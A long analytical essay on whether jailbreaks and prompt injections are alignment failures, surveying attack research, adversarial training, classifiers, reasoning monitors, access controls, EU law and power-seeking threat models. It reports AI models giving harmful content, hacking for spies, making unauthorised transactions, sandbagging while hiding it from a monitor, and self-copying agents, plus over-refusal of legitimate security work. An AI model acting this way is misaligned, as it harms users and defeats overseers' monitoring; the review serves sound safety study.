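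Millière also tested DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some conversations, the reasoning mentioned a safety concern, but the answer gave the harmful content anyway. Millière says these written concerns seemed to have little effect on the answers. If so, they are poor evidence about the process that produced the answers, even if they make it look as though R1 recognized the harm and helped regardless. In another conversation, the user claimed that his life depended on getting dangerous information. R1 refused in its final answer, but its visible reasoning had already included the information. This seems to be a failure of competence, since R1 made the intended decision to refuse.

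People fall for such tricks too. A caller with convincing credentials might get an employee to hand over confidential files by claiming that a deadline is minutes away, and few would conclude that the employee was disloyal. Millière answers that people are far more resistant than language models because they can stop and think, and that they fail mostly when they are hurried, overloaded or upset. These excuses do not apply to an AI system, and he would want one that could do great harm to resist manipulation better than people do.

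Millière's comparison of people and models is not quite fair, because an attacker can try the same request on a chatbot thousands of times, and the chatbot may have no record of earlier conversations. An employee who forgot every phone call as soon as it ended would probably also hand over the files eventually if a swindler could call ten thousand times. Millière cites no test of people under those conditions. His claim that people are more resistant is plausible for a single attempt, but how often they would give in after repeated attempts is unknown.

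Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2025 he concluded that a determined attacker could fairly easily get harmful output from any current model, but in 2026 FAR.AI's testers failed to jailbreak two of the four models they tried. He had seen promise in deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they reply. It is not clear from FAR.AI's results whether this kind of training explains the newer models' resistance.

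Millière defines alignment by behaviour so that he doesn't have to say whether language models have values. An attack that makes a chatbot break its norms therefore counts as an alignment failure, whatever the underlying cause. To reach the same conclusion under Carlsmith's definition, Millière also needs his claim that the chatbot's trained priorities are at fault.

### What an attack changes in a language model

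In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks. One is competing objectives. Safety training conflicts with what the model learned from predicting text and following instructions, and an attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by going against both. The other is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers much less than the vast range of text a model learns from, so the model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

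*Jailbroken* used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of spring 2023, with access only to the chat window. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 taken from the companies' own safety testing. Any reply that addressed the request counted as a success, whether or not it was accurate. In a control test, one attack stopped working on every request when its instructions were reversed. This supports the view that the attack worked because of competing objectives, since its success depended on what the model was told to do and not merely on the prompt being unusual. The paper also argues that making models larger would not remove the conflict between objectives.

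The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is still under study. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether attacks that a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, and reports support for this explanation.

Competing objectives fit Carlsmith's definition of misalignment well, since the model gives its goals the wrong weights. Mismatched generalisation is harder to classify. The model understands the request well enough to answer it, but it may have learned to refuse certain forms of request instead of to prevent harm, which would be a fault in its objective. Alternatively, it may have learned the right objective but fail to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, as a person might miss a threat made in a foreign language she speaks adequately.

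The blog post *jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* argues that a jailbroken system counts as misaligned, because jailbreaks suggest that training gave it a different objective from the intended one (inner misalignment). The rule against helping people do serious harm is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced, and models seem to know it even while they break it. A model that had really adopted the rule would apply it in any language or format.

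Several readers disagreed in the comments. One cited the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have convinced him that it is a simulation. Being fooled does not show that he had bad values. Another reader replied that someone who is talked into knowingly committing murder is unethical. These two examples match the false pharmacist and the thief whose request the chatbot understood. A third reader argued that many jailbreaks change the apparent moral facts, so the model does what would be right if the jailbreak's story were true. Nobody in the exchange had counted how many successful attacks are of each kind.

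### The first words of a reply

Research on how a reply unfolds offers more direct evidence. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, including its own earlier words. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the small model Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training as it replied to harmful requests. At each position in the reply, they measured how much the two versions' probabilities for the next token differed, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

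An attacker who can write the first few words of the reply skips the part of the reply that training changed most. When Bach and colleagues supplied the first four tokens, the attack succeeded 47.5% of the time. They then reduced the probability of tokens that the untrained model favoured more than the trained one did, and the success rate fell to 0.2%.

Their explanation is that training corrects early words most strongly and later ones less. The experiment supports only part of this, showing that pushing the model away from its untrained habits during a reply can stop the attack. But the change widened the gap at every position, to about 10 at the start and 6 later, far more than safety training had. So the result doesn't show that the later words were the cause, or why training had left them nearly unchanged.

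If refusal depends mainly on the first few words, it is odd to say that the model has a steady aim of preventing harm. A person with that aim would stop if she found herself halfway through a dangerous explanation. But the attack also makes it unclear who is speaking. The model continues from a text in which it appears to have agreed already, and that text may be its only record of what it would have chosen. An agent that mistakes planted text for its user's instruction may be making a similar error about the user's words instead of its own.

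### Inputs that bring out another persona

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, asked whether an input could undo safety training altogether. Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and some research suggests that this works much like brief extra training. Training one model further on only 100 hostile questions and answers made it give harmful replies to new questions more than 99% of the time. If examples in a prompt work similarly, an attacker could temporarily get much the same effect with a prompt alone. Millière acknowledges that most of the evidence for this similarity comes from simplified models.

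This challenges Carlsmith's distinction between inputs and changes to the system, because his comparison with brain surgery is less helpful if some conversations have the effect of surgery. His distinction is still the right one for judging a deployed system, because strangers can type into a chatbot but can't edit its weights.

Millière also suggests that models learn to imitate types of speaker and their dispositions, and that a prompt can elicit a type that behaves badly. Wolf and colleagues' mixture of a good and a bad writer expresses the same idea mathematically. One reader of the inner-misalignment post went further and argued that only agents can be aligned or misaligned, that a language model can produce many personas, and that asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether humanity is left-handed. On this view, the assistant persona keeps its good objectives while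 a different persona answers the attacker. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Carlsmith's definitions support the author's position, since they apply to the system that receives the input, and a company deploys the whole model.

A model's persona can change without an attacker. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, told a *New York Times* journalist during a two-hour conversation that it would like to be human and was in love with him. Microsoft added instructions to the hidden text that opened each conversation, and the behaviour became much more acceptable. In the discussion *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, commenters distinguished such exchanges from tricks that make a model say something offensive. Nobody seemed to have crafted the inputs to produce Bing Chat's behaviour, and neither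 Microsoft nor the users appeared to want it. Of the real examples here, it is the closest to an agent adopting an aim of its own, although odd declarations in a chat are very different from an agent hiding copies of itself on a company's computers.

Researchers in 2025 looked for something like a persona inside models. *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, by yongzx, lists studies of models that became broadly misaligned after further training, including one by Wang and colleagues on a persona that causes the misalignment. Because these studies changed the models' weights, they make it more plausible that a model contains such a persona but don't show that a prompt can bring it out. Even if a prompt can, jailbreaks that leave the assistant's usual manner intact would need a different explanation.

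### Behaviour under attack as part of alignment

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues avoid these questions about causes in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They ask whether a model stays aligned on the worst input an attacker can find, and call this property adversarial alignment. Their test covers both a hostile user and a third party whose text an honest user's assistant reads. It considers only the output, so it does not distinguish between deception, bad priorities and a change of persona.

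This approach makes a system easier to test, because developers can observe its outputs but have to infer its objectives. The experiments also showed that a failed attack does not prove that no successful input exists. The best existing text attack succeeded 61% of the time against a chat model without safety training and 8% of the time against Vicuna, a version with safety training. But when the researchers set up problems that they knew had a successful input, such attacks still failed to find it. Altered images, by contrast, easily made models that accept pictures produce harmful text.

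Counting every such output as misalignment makes the category very broad, however. In these experiments, an attack succeeded if the model's reply contained a chosen toxic word. A model's response to an image optimized to make it swear may reveal as little about its objectives as a knee-jerk reflex reveals about a patient's intentions. Worst-case tests also measure something closer to full alignment than to practical alignment, since they count inputs that nobody may ever send. The paper gives a reason to accept this strictness for very advanced systems. If such a system had to be aligned to prevent an existential catastrophe, one successful attack could be devastating. That argument concerns the harm a failure would do, and it would apply equally to a system that had perfect objectives but had been deceived.

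### Trying to do what the principal wants

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines misalignment much more narrowly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called an AI intent aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". In his usage, an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what its principal, the person it works for, wants. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

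The verdict on a manipulated system then depends on who its principal is.

| Test case | With the user as principal | With the developer as principal |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot talked into helping a thief | Aligned, since it is trying to do what he wants | Misaligned if it registered the harm |
| Agent that obeys planted text | Aligned if it took the text for the user's, misaligned if it obeys anyone | Same verdict |
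| Chatbot that believes the false pharmacist | Aligned | Aligned |
| Agent that hides copies of itself | Misaligned | Misaligned |

If the user is the principal, a jailbreak can even look like a success, because the user asked for something and got it. Most developers would reject that description, but it is partly right in that the chatbot that helped the thief remained under human control, unlike the agent that hid copies of itself.

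Intent alignment fits how we judge people better than the other definitions do. We don't call a clerk disloyal for opening the safe at gunpoint or trusting a forged letter. Threats against a chatbot are mostly invented, so coercing it usually means deceiving it. If the threat is real, as when someone is actually holding a hostage, the developer may not have decided what she wants the chatbot to do. In that case, the question of whether the chatbot is "trying to do what she wants" has no definite answer.

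Because the narrow definition treats resistance to manipulation as a matter of competence, readers may mistake it for a minor technical matter. But an assistant that sincerely tries to serve its user will still follow a stranger's instructions if it can't tell them from hers. Christiano has also acknowledged that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what counts as an AI system's motive. For example, it is hard to say what motive to attribute to a language model that refuses at the start of a reply but complies after four planted tokens.

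### Misuse and misalignment

Many people would call the first case only misuse. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, distinguishes the usual categories by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and in an accident nobody in charge wanted it. Grace doubts that these categories help much with particular scenarios. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

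Manipulated systems partly support these doubts. The thief wanted the outcome, but he got it only because the chatbot's priorities were wrong, so the event is misuse and may also be misalignment. The owner of the stolen invoices did not misuse anything, although the stranger who planted the text did. If an attacker deliberately induces an agent to hide copies of itself, then on Grace's wording both a person and an AI wanted the outcome.

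Dropping the distinction would also have drawbacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes how people already use "misalignment" for behaviour that differs greatly in seriousness and purpose, from ordinary factual errors to strategic action. A company can ban a thief's account, but banning users won't fix an agent that misbehaves with honest ones. Asking who wanted an outcome helps in choosing a response, as long as nobody assumes that only one party can be at fault.

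### When the answer affects practical alignment

The imaginary chatbot from earlier, with its 200 successful attacks a day, could still be practically aligned on Carlsmith's definition, despite the harm it did, if every attack were a pure deception like the false pharmacist's. A single case in which it registered the harm and helped because of its priorities would be enough to make it misaligned. So unless nearly all jailbreaks turn out to work by deception, a busy public chatbot that people can jailbreak is very likely to fail the standard, however we settle the disputed cases. How we settle them matters more for a system with few attackers or only one known weakness.

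The cause of a single successful attack can determine whether a system is practically PS-aligned. A chatbot that helps a thief is not trying to gain power. But when Claude broke into organisations' networks for the spies, it gained access that its developer never intended. If it believed that it was testing a client's defences, the cause was a false belief and the behaviour falls outside Carlsmith's definition. If it would have carried on knowing the truth, the cause was its objectives. An agent that hides copies of itself for its own ends is not practically PS-aligned, regardless of who wrote the input.

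Some of the disagreement is only about words. If a chatbot believed the false pharmacist, Carlini and colleagues would call that a failure of adversarial alignment and Christiano would not call the chatbot misaligned, yet both could accept the same account of what it did and why. Carlsmith suggests that, if necessary, we could stop talking about alignment and consider only unintended behaviour, or only catastrophic behaviour.

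The cause of a failure still matters when it predicts what the system will do on other inputs. If an agent forwards invoices because it follows any instruction it reads, it will probably also act on an honest colleague's email asking someone else to cancel a booking. A developer could look for that failure in ordinary traffic. If the agent confuses a stranger with its user only when the stranger imitates her, ordinary email will rarely trigger the failure, and the developer will need to test the agent with people trying to deceive it.

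## Defences that change the system or restrict its inputs

If testers trick the inbox agent into forwarding invoices to a stranger, its developer can retrain it to ignore planted instructions or block emails that contain them. These are Carlsmith's two tasks: enlarging the set of inputs $X$ on which the system behaves well, and keeping all other inputs away from it. Both kinds of defence change what attackers send and how many of them try, and both can make the system worse for people who mean no harm.

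### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to do well on average. If $L(s,x)$ measures how badly system $s$ handles input $x$, and $P$ is the distribution of typical inputs, the developer looks for

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[L(s,x)\right].$$

*Adversarial training* aims at the worst case instead:

$$\min_s\ \max_{x\in T} L(s,x).$$

Here $T$ is the set of inputs that the threat model lets an attacker send. For each candidate system, the attacker picks the input in $T$ that causes the highest loss, and the developer picks the system whose worst-case loss is lowest. If the developer reduced this loss to zero, no attacker within the threat model could make the system fail.

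Nobody can compute the maximum for a language model, because $T$ contains every text that an attacker could write. Developers approximate it by searching for inputs that cause failures, training on what they find, and searching again. A search can miss inputs much worse than any it finds, so the training reduces an underestimate of the true loss. After nine rounds of this training, KataGo could beat nearly all its earlier attackers but still lost to a new one.

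Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of the method on language models, reported in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a task in which one kind of failure stood in for a catastrophe and people could easily recognise it. One model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character, and the first model then wrote another.

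The team trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled pieces of fan fiction and attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would pass. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones, which gave another 12,514 training examples. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that suggested wording changes. After each round the team trained a new classifier, replacing some of the original data to keep the total the same.

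| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The same, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

A developer who tested only on ordinary continuations would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing. The time attackers needed to find a failure doubled to 44 minutes, though that would still not stop a determined attacker for long. The times also depend on who is attacking. Using the same tool, the researchers found more blatant failures than their contractors had, because the researchers searched differently.

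Readers in this experiment liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, even though the filter blocked a quarter of harmless sentences, because the story-writing model could produce another sentence whenever one was blocked. A chatbot user whose harmless question is refused has no such substitute.

### Training against an automated attacker

Human attackers are slow, and OpenAI has largely replaced them in training with a model. By December 2025, it was using automated attacks to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Its later attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and still finished its original task. Defenders had to finish the task because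 a model can resist most attacks by doing nothing.

In each practice scenario, a threat model specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios in one set of tests against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also got a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

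OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts to override its instructions. The test used new scenarios but the same attacker as in training, so the figure mainly measures resistance to that attacker. OpenAI reported no loss of ordinary abilities and no rise in unnecessary refusals, but this was its own assessment.

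The next model gives a better idea of how far such gains extend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and reports two tests of planted instructions:

- In OpenAI's own automated test, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer.
- In a test by Gray Swan using 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

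If every attempt in Gray Swan's test had the same chance of success, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a 3.5-fold improvement. The two tests used different attacks, so some of the gap may not come from training. But we should expect a smaller gain against attacks from outside the company, and Gray Swan had collected its attacks by April 2026, before anyone outside could study Astra. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences tested by their developers only on fixed attacks often looked much stronger than they were, against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

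A failure rate of 0.21% is also less reassuring for an agent that strangers can write to repeatedly. If each planted message independently had that chance of working, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 messages worked.

In the mixture model, adversarial training lowers the attackers' success rate $a$ and pushes those who persist towards attacks the training didn't cover. An obvious choice for them is to split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, which still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in Kothamasu and colleagues' tests after its training against GPT-Red.

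### Classifiers around the model

A classifier that screens prompts keeps some inputs from reaching the model, which is the simplest way to carry out Carlsmith's second task. A classifier that screens replies lets the hostile input through but blocks the answer. In that case the model has failed, but the system has not if the developer defines it to include the classifier.

Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened both prompts and replies. The company wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules defining harmful and acceptable content. It used these rules to generate artificial training examples, then trained one classifier on prompts and another on replies. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the rules and generate new examples. The drawbacks were that this version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computation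 needed to run the model, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Testers had found ways past the first version, but these made the model less useful to them. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. This loss gives attackers who need expert help less reason to attack. The large difference between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that other attacks may do less damage to the answers.

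Their new design judges each reply together with its prompt. To save computation, a *linear probe* first checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. The probe is a very simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing. Because it reads the model's internal workings, it falls outside Ball and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which assumed a filter without full access to them.

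To compare designs, the team paid people to look for jailbreaks that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Relative computation | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
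|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply judged together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large. If the rebuilt version had the same 23% overhead as the first, the final design would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The gain in security is harder to establish because so few attempts succeeded. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. These numbers can't be used to rank the last three designs.

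Participants in the paid programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get all eight answers out of the final design, and none found a way. This is good evidence about those participants, but it may not hold for other attackers. The third design in the table also survived the programme, yet expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

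Even if a classifier refuses only 0.05% of traffic, most of the people it refuses may be innocent, because ordinary users far outnumber attackers. The imaginary chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them hostile. If each conversation is one query, the classifier would refuse 5,000 a day, and at least 4,000 of those would come from ordinary users even if it caught every attacker. At the original 0.38%, at least 37,000 would. Most developers would accept 4,000 interrupted conversations to prevent help with a nerve agent, but not to prevent a rude poem. It makes sense that Anthropic built these classifiers for weapons and not for everything the model should refuse.

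Some attackers will respond to a company's classifier by taking their questions to a less protected model. This lowers attackers' share of the inputs the company receives, but it makes the public safer only if the other model is less capable.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

For agents, OpenAI also uses monitors that check Astra's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task. These monitors are mainly meant to catch misaligned behaviour that no attacker caused, but they could also catch a manipulated agent. They are weakened by relying partly on reasoning that the model itself writes.

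In one test, OpenAI instructed its models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice exam on dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was present but did not ask it to evade the monitor, the model did not conceal anything.

In this case, the instruction to hide came from OpenAI. An outsider would first have to get Astra to accept such an instruction, and the training against prompt injection makes that harder. The two defences are therefore less independent than they appear, because an input that defeats the training could also ask the model to keep anything suspicious out of its reasoning.

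### Keeping instructions apart from data

A well-written database program sends commands and customers' data through separate channels, so a command that a customer types into the "name" box doesn't run. A language model has no separate channels, so it receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens.

Developers partly make up for this by labelling where each piece of text came from and training the model to rank the sources. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and text from a web page or an email has no authority of its own. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by attackers posing as users to override higher-ranked instructions. Because the model learns the ranking through training, the right wording might still get around it.

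A stricter design enforces the separation outside the model. For the inbox agent, one model would see only the user's request and decide on the steps, such as opening the inbox and producing a summary. A second model would read the emails but have no tools, so it could only return text for the summary. An instruction to forward the invoices would then reach a model that can't forward anything, so the developer wouldn't have to predict how an attacker might phrase it.

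The design makes the agent less useful because the user can no longer tell it to do whatever her accountant asks in his latest email, which would require it to follow instructions in an email. An attacker can also still influence the content of the summary. If a fraudster's email contains a false account number and the summary includes it, the user may send money to that account herself.

Asking the user to approve important actions is a compromise. OpenAI measured its effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A policy on when to ask reduced the share of relevant tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and reduced Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests were difficult mostly because the circumstances were confusing, not because of planted text, so they only suggest how well approval would work against an attacker.

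Requiring human approval changes what an attacker has to write, because a request to pay a bill must look reasonable to a person as well as to the AI system. But approval requests interrupt people, and those who have to approve twenty harmless actions a day may start approving without reading.

### Limits on who gets access

A developer can also keep hostile users away from a system's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this with Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

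The public version of Astra reviews code for weaknesses and repairs them, but it refuses more advanced requests such as building a working demonstration of an attack (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Only a small group of testers had the full abilities at first. They included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access through Daybreak, its programme for approved security workers, which it enlarged in August. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access.

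Training can't fully protect a model against false cover stories. Nothing in a conversation could have disproved the one told by the spies who used Claude, for example. An access programme can vet users by checking their identity outside the conversation, where a good story isn't enough. Attackers must then pass the vetting or take over an approved account, and few will manage either. Vetting also makes stolen accounts more valuable, so the remaining attackers will probably be more capable.

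Checking users does not stop hostile text from reaching the model. Security workers may be especially exposed to it because their job involves giving the model files and messages that attackers wrote.

For everybody else, protection depends on the model's refusals and the classifiers around it. On a set of jailbreaks for cyber-attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more often for accounts it considers higher risk. That should help against users with a known record of misuse, but a banned user can open a new account that has no history to judge.

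Much of the burden has fallen on legitimate security workers. When OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and some work that does not appear to concern security. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may also find it harder to qualify for access than a bank does, though a flaw in either one's code would be useful to attackers.

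### Which inputs the law makes a developer answer for

Practical alignment concerns the inputs a system will actually receive, which nobody knows in advance, so a law needs a test that a developer can apply beforehand. The European Union's AI Act uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or foreseeable interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse along with those of intended use. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

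Article 15(5) deals with attackers more directly by requiring high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, which the Act calls adversarial examples. This term is close in meaning to "adversarially selected input".

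A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a clear case, since the Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk. Some applicants already hide text in their applications telling an AI system to recommend them, so the company can hardly call the practice unforeseeable. It is responsible for guarding against such hidden instructions even if it didn't foresee their exact wording.

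Jailbreaks fit the article less well. A chatbot's own user is not obviously an unauthorised third party, and a model that recognises a harmful request and helps anyway has not obviously made a mistake. General chatbots are also mostly outside the high-risk category. Article 55(1)(a) is more relevant to them. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. Article 55(1)(a) sets no maximum attack success rate and no number of attempts for testers to make, so two companies could comply with very different amounts of effort.

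The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, changed the dates of these duties. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Assess reasonably foreseeable misuse (Article 9) and resist attacks (Article 15(5)) | Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, education or biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
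| The same | Providers of high-risk systems built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a)) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, unchanged by the Omnibus |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption suits systems that face attackers much less well than systems whose risks come from their design, because attackers can find new ways to make a system fail without any change to its design.

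## Whether avoiding catastrophe requires alignment that withstands attack

An attacker who tricks an agent into forwarding invoices does limited harm, and the developer can repair the agent afterwards. A much worse possibility is that an input sets a very capable system seeking power and nobody can stop it. The argument for taking this seriously has four premises:

1. Powerful AI systems will receive inputs that people chose to make them fail.
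2. Inputs that make these systems fail exist, and attackers can find them.
3. Some of the failures will be misaligned power-seeking.
4. One such failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all four are true, avoiding catastrophe requires a system that withstands attack or a reliable way of keeping hostile inputs from it.

A system is practically PS-aligned only if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it actually receives. The first three premises are therefore enough to show that a vulnerable system is not practically PS-aligned. An agent that seized a country's power stations would fail this standard, but so would one that once took an off-limits password because it put finishing its task above its instructions. Only the last premise distinguishes these two cases.

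### Whether powerful systems will face attackers and lose

Attackers already send hostile inputs to systems that the public can use or write to, and there is no reason to expect them to spare more powerful ones. But the most powerful systems may not be public, a possibility that *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) discusses. Developers could train a vulnerable system on a network with no outside connection, or let only a short list of people use it. FAR.AI thought protecting a system from outsiders in this way would be a challenging but solvable problem.

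Isolation makes a system less useful, however, and a highly capable system would attract attacks from governments with large resources and AI systems of their own. Companies are also making systems less isolated by letting agents work with one another. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists messages between agents as an emerging channel of attack, through which one compromised agent could affect several organisations. A developer could still make the first premise false for a particular system, but the system would lose much of its intended use.

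Researchers have found inputs that cause failures in nearly every system they have attacked hard, and theorems show that such inputs must exist for some kinds of model. An agent that resists most attacks can still fail if the attacker keeps trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which attackers who openly told agents to break their rules succeeded in 3.4% of about 50,000 attempts. Attacks that hid instructions in ordinary-looking material succeeded equally often. If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

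Defences may improve enough to make the second premise false. In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI on which a large part of the world economy depends, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick the system into giving them 10% more in a trade.

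Cryptography gives some hope that alignment can be made to withstand attack. For decades, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny, and cryptographers still believe it is secure in practice. But a cipher has one narrow job and everyone agrees on what breaking it means, whereas developers have no comparably exact definition of what an agent must never do.

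In results published in July 2026, FAR.AI's testers failed to jailbreak two leading models into helping with weapons or hacking. This is weak evidence about inputs that would make a system seek power, which may be much rarer or much harder to find.

### Whether an attack would turn a system towards power

Most attackers want an AI system to serve their own purposes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists aims such as obtaining prohibited content, stealing data and causing unauthorised actions. A thief who hijacks an agent gains nothing if it starts acquiring computers for itself.

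Carlsmith also separates the two problems. In a footnote to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he sets aside people who search for special inputs that would make an AI go rogue. He classes them under misuse, alongside people who bypass safeguards to get help with biological weapons. Classifying such an attack as misuse doesn't make it less dangerous if the AI continues to seek power after the attacker has left.

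An attacker could also cause power-seeking without intending to. According to a claim known as *instrumental convergence*, power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with a faulty goal will tend to seek it. OpenAI saw a rudimentary version when it trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded them only for staying hidden or for spotting the other team, but they learned to take control of boxes and ramps and lock them in place. If a fraudster's email gave an accounts agent the goal of collecting as many payments as possible, and the agent could foresee that staff would shut it down, copying itself elsewhere would help it collect more.

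A hijacked agent need not reason this way. Training presumably discourages visible power-seeking, so an agent might pursue a bad goal competently without ever considering seeking power. It is unclear how easy such an agent would be to build, since it would have to understand that power would help and still consistently leave power-seeking out of its plans.

Some attackers want an agent to gain access to things, as the spies who used Claude did. In that case the power goes to the attackers. This could be disastrous if a government hijacked its rivals' systems, but people would still be in charge. The catastrophe in Carlsmith's 2021 argument requires AI systems to end up with the power.

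The attackers might be other AI systems. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by Evan Hubinger, describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so with more time to think or more information about its situation. Hubinger writes that this kind of failure could be quite difficult to avoid if other AI systems could identify the circumstances that would make the model deceptive.

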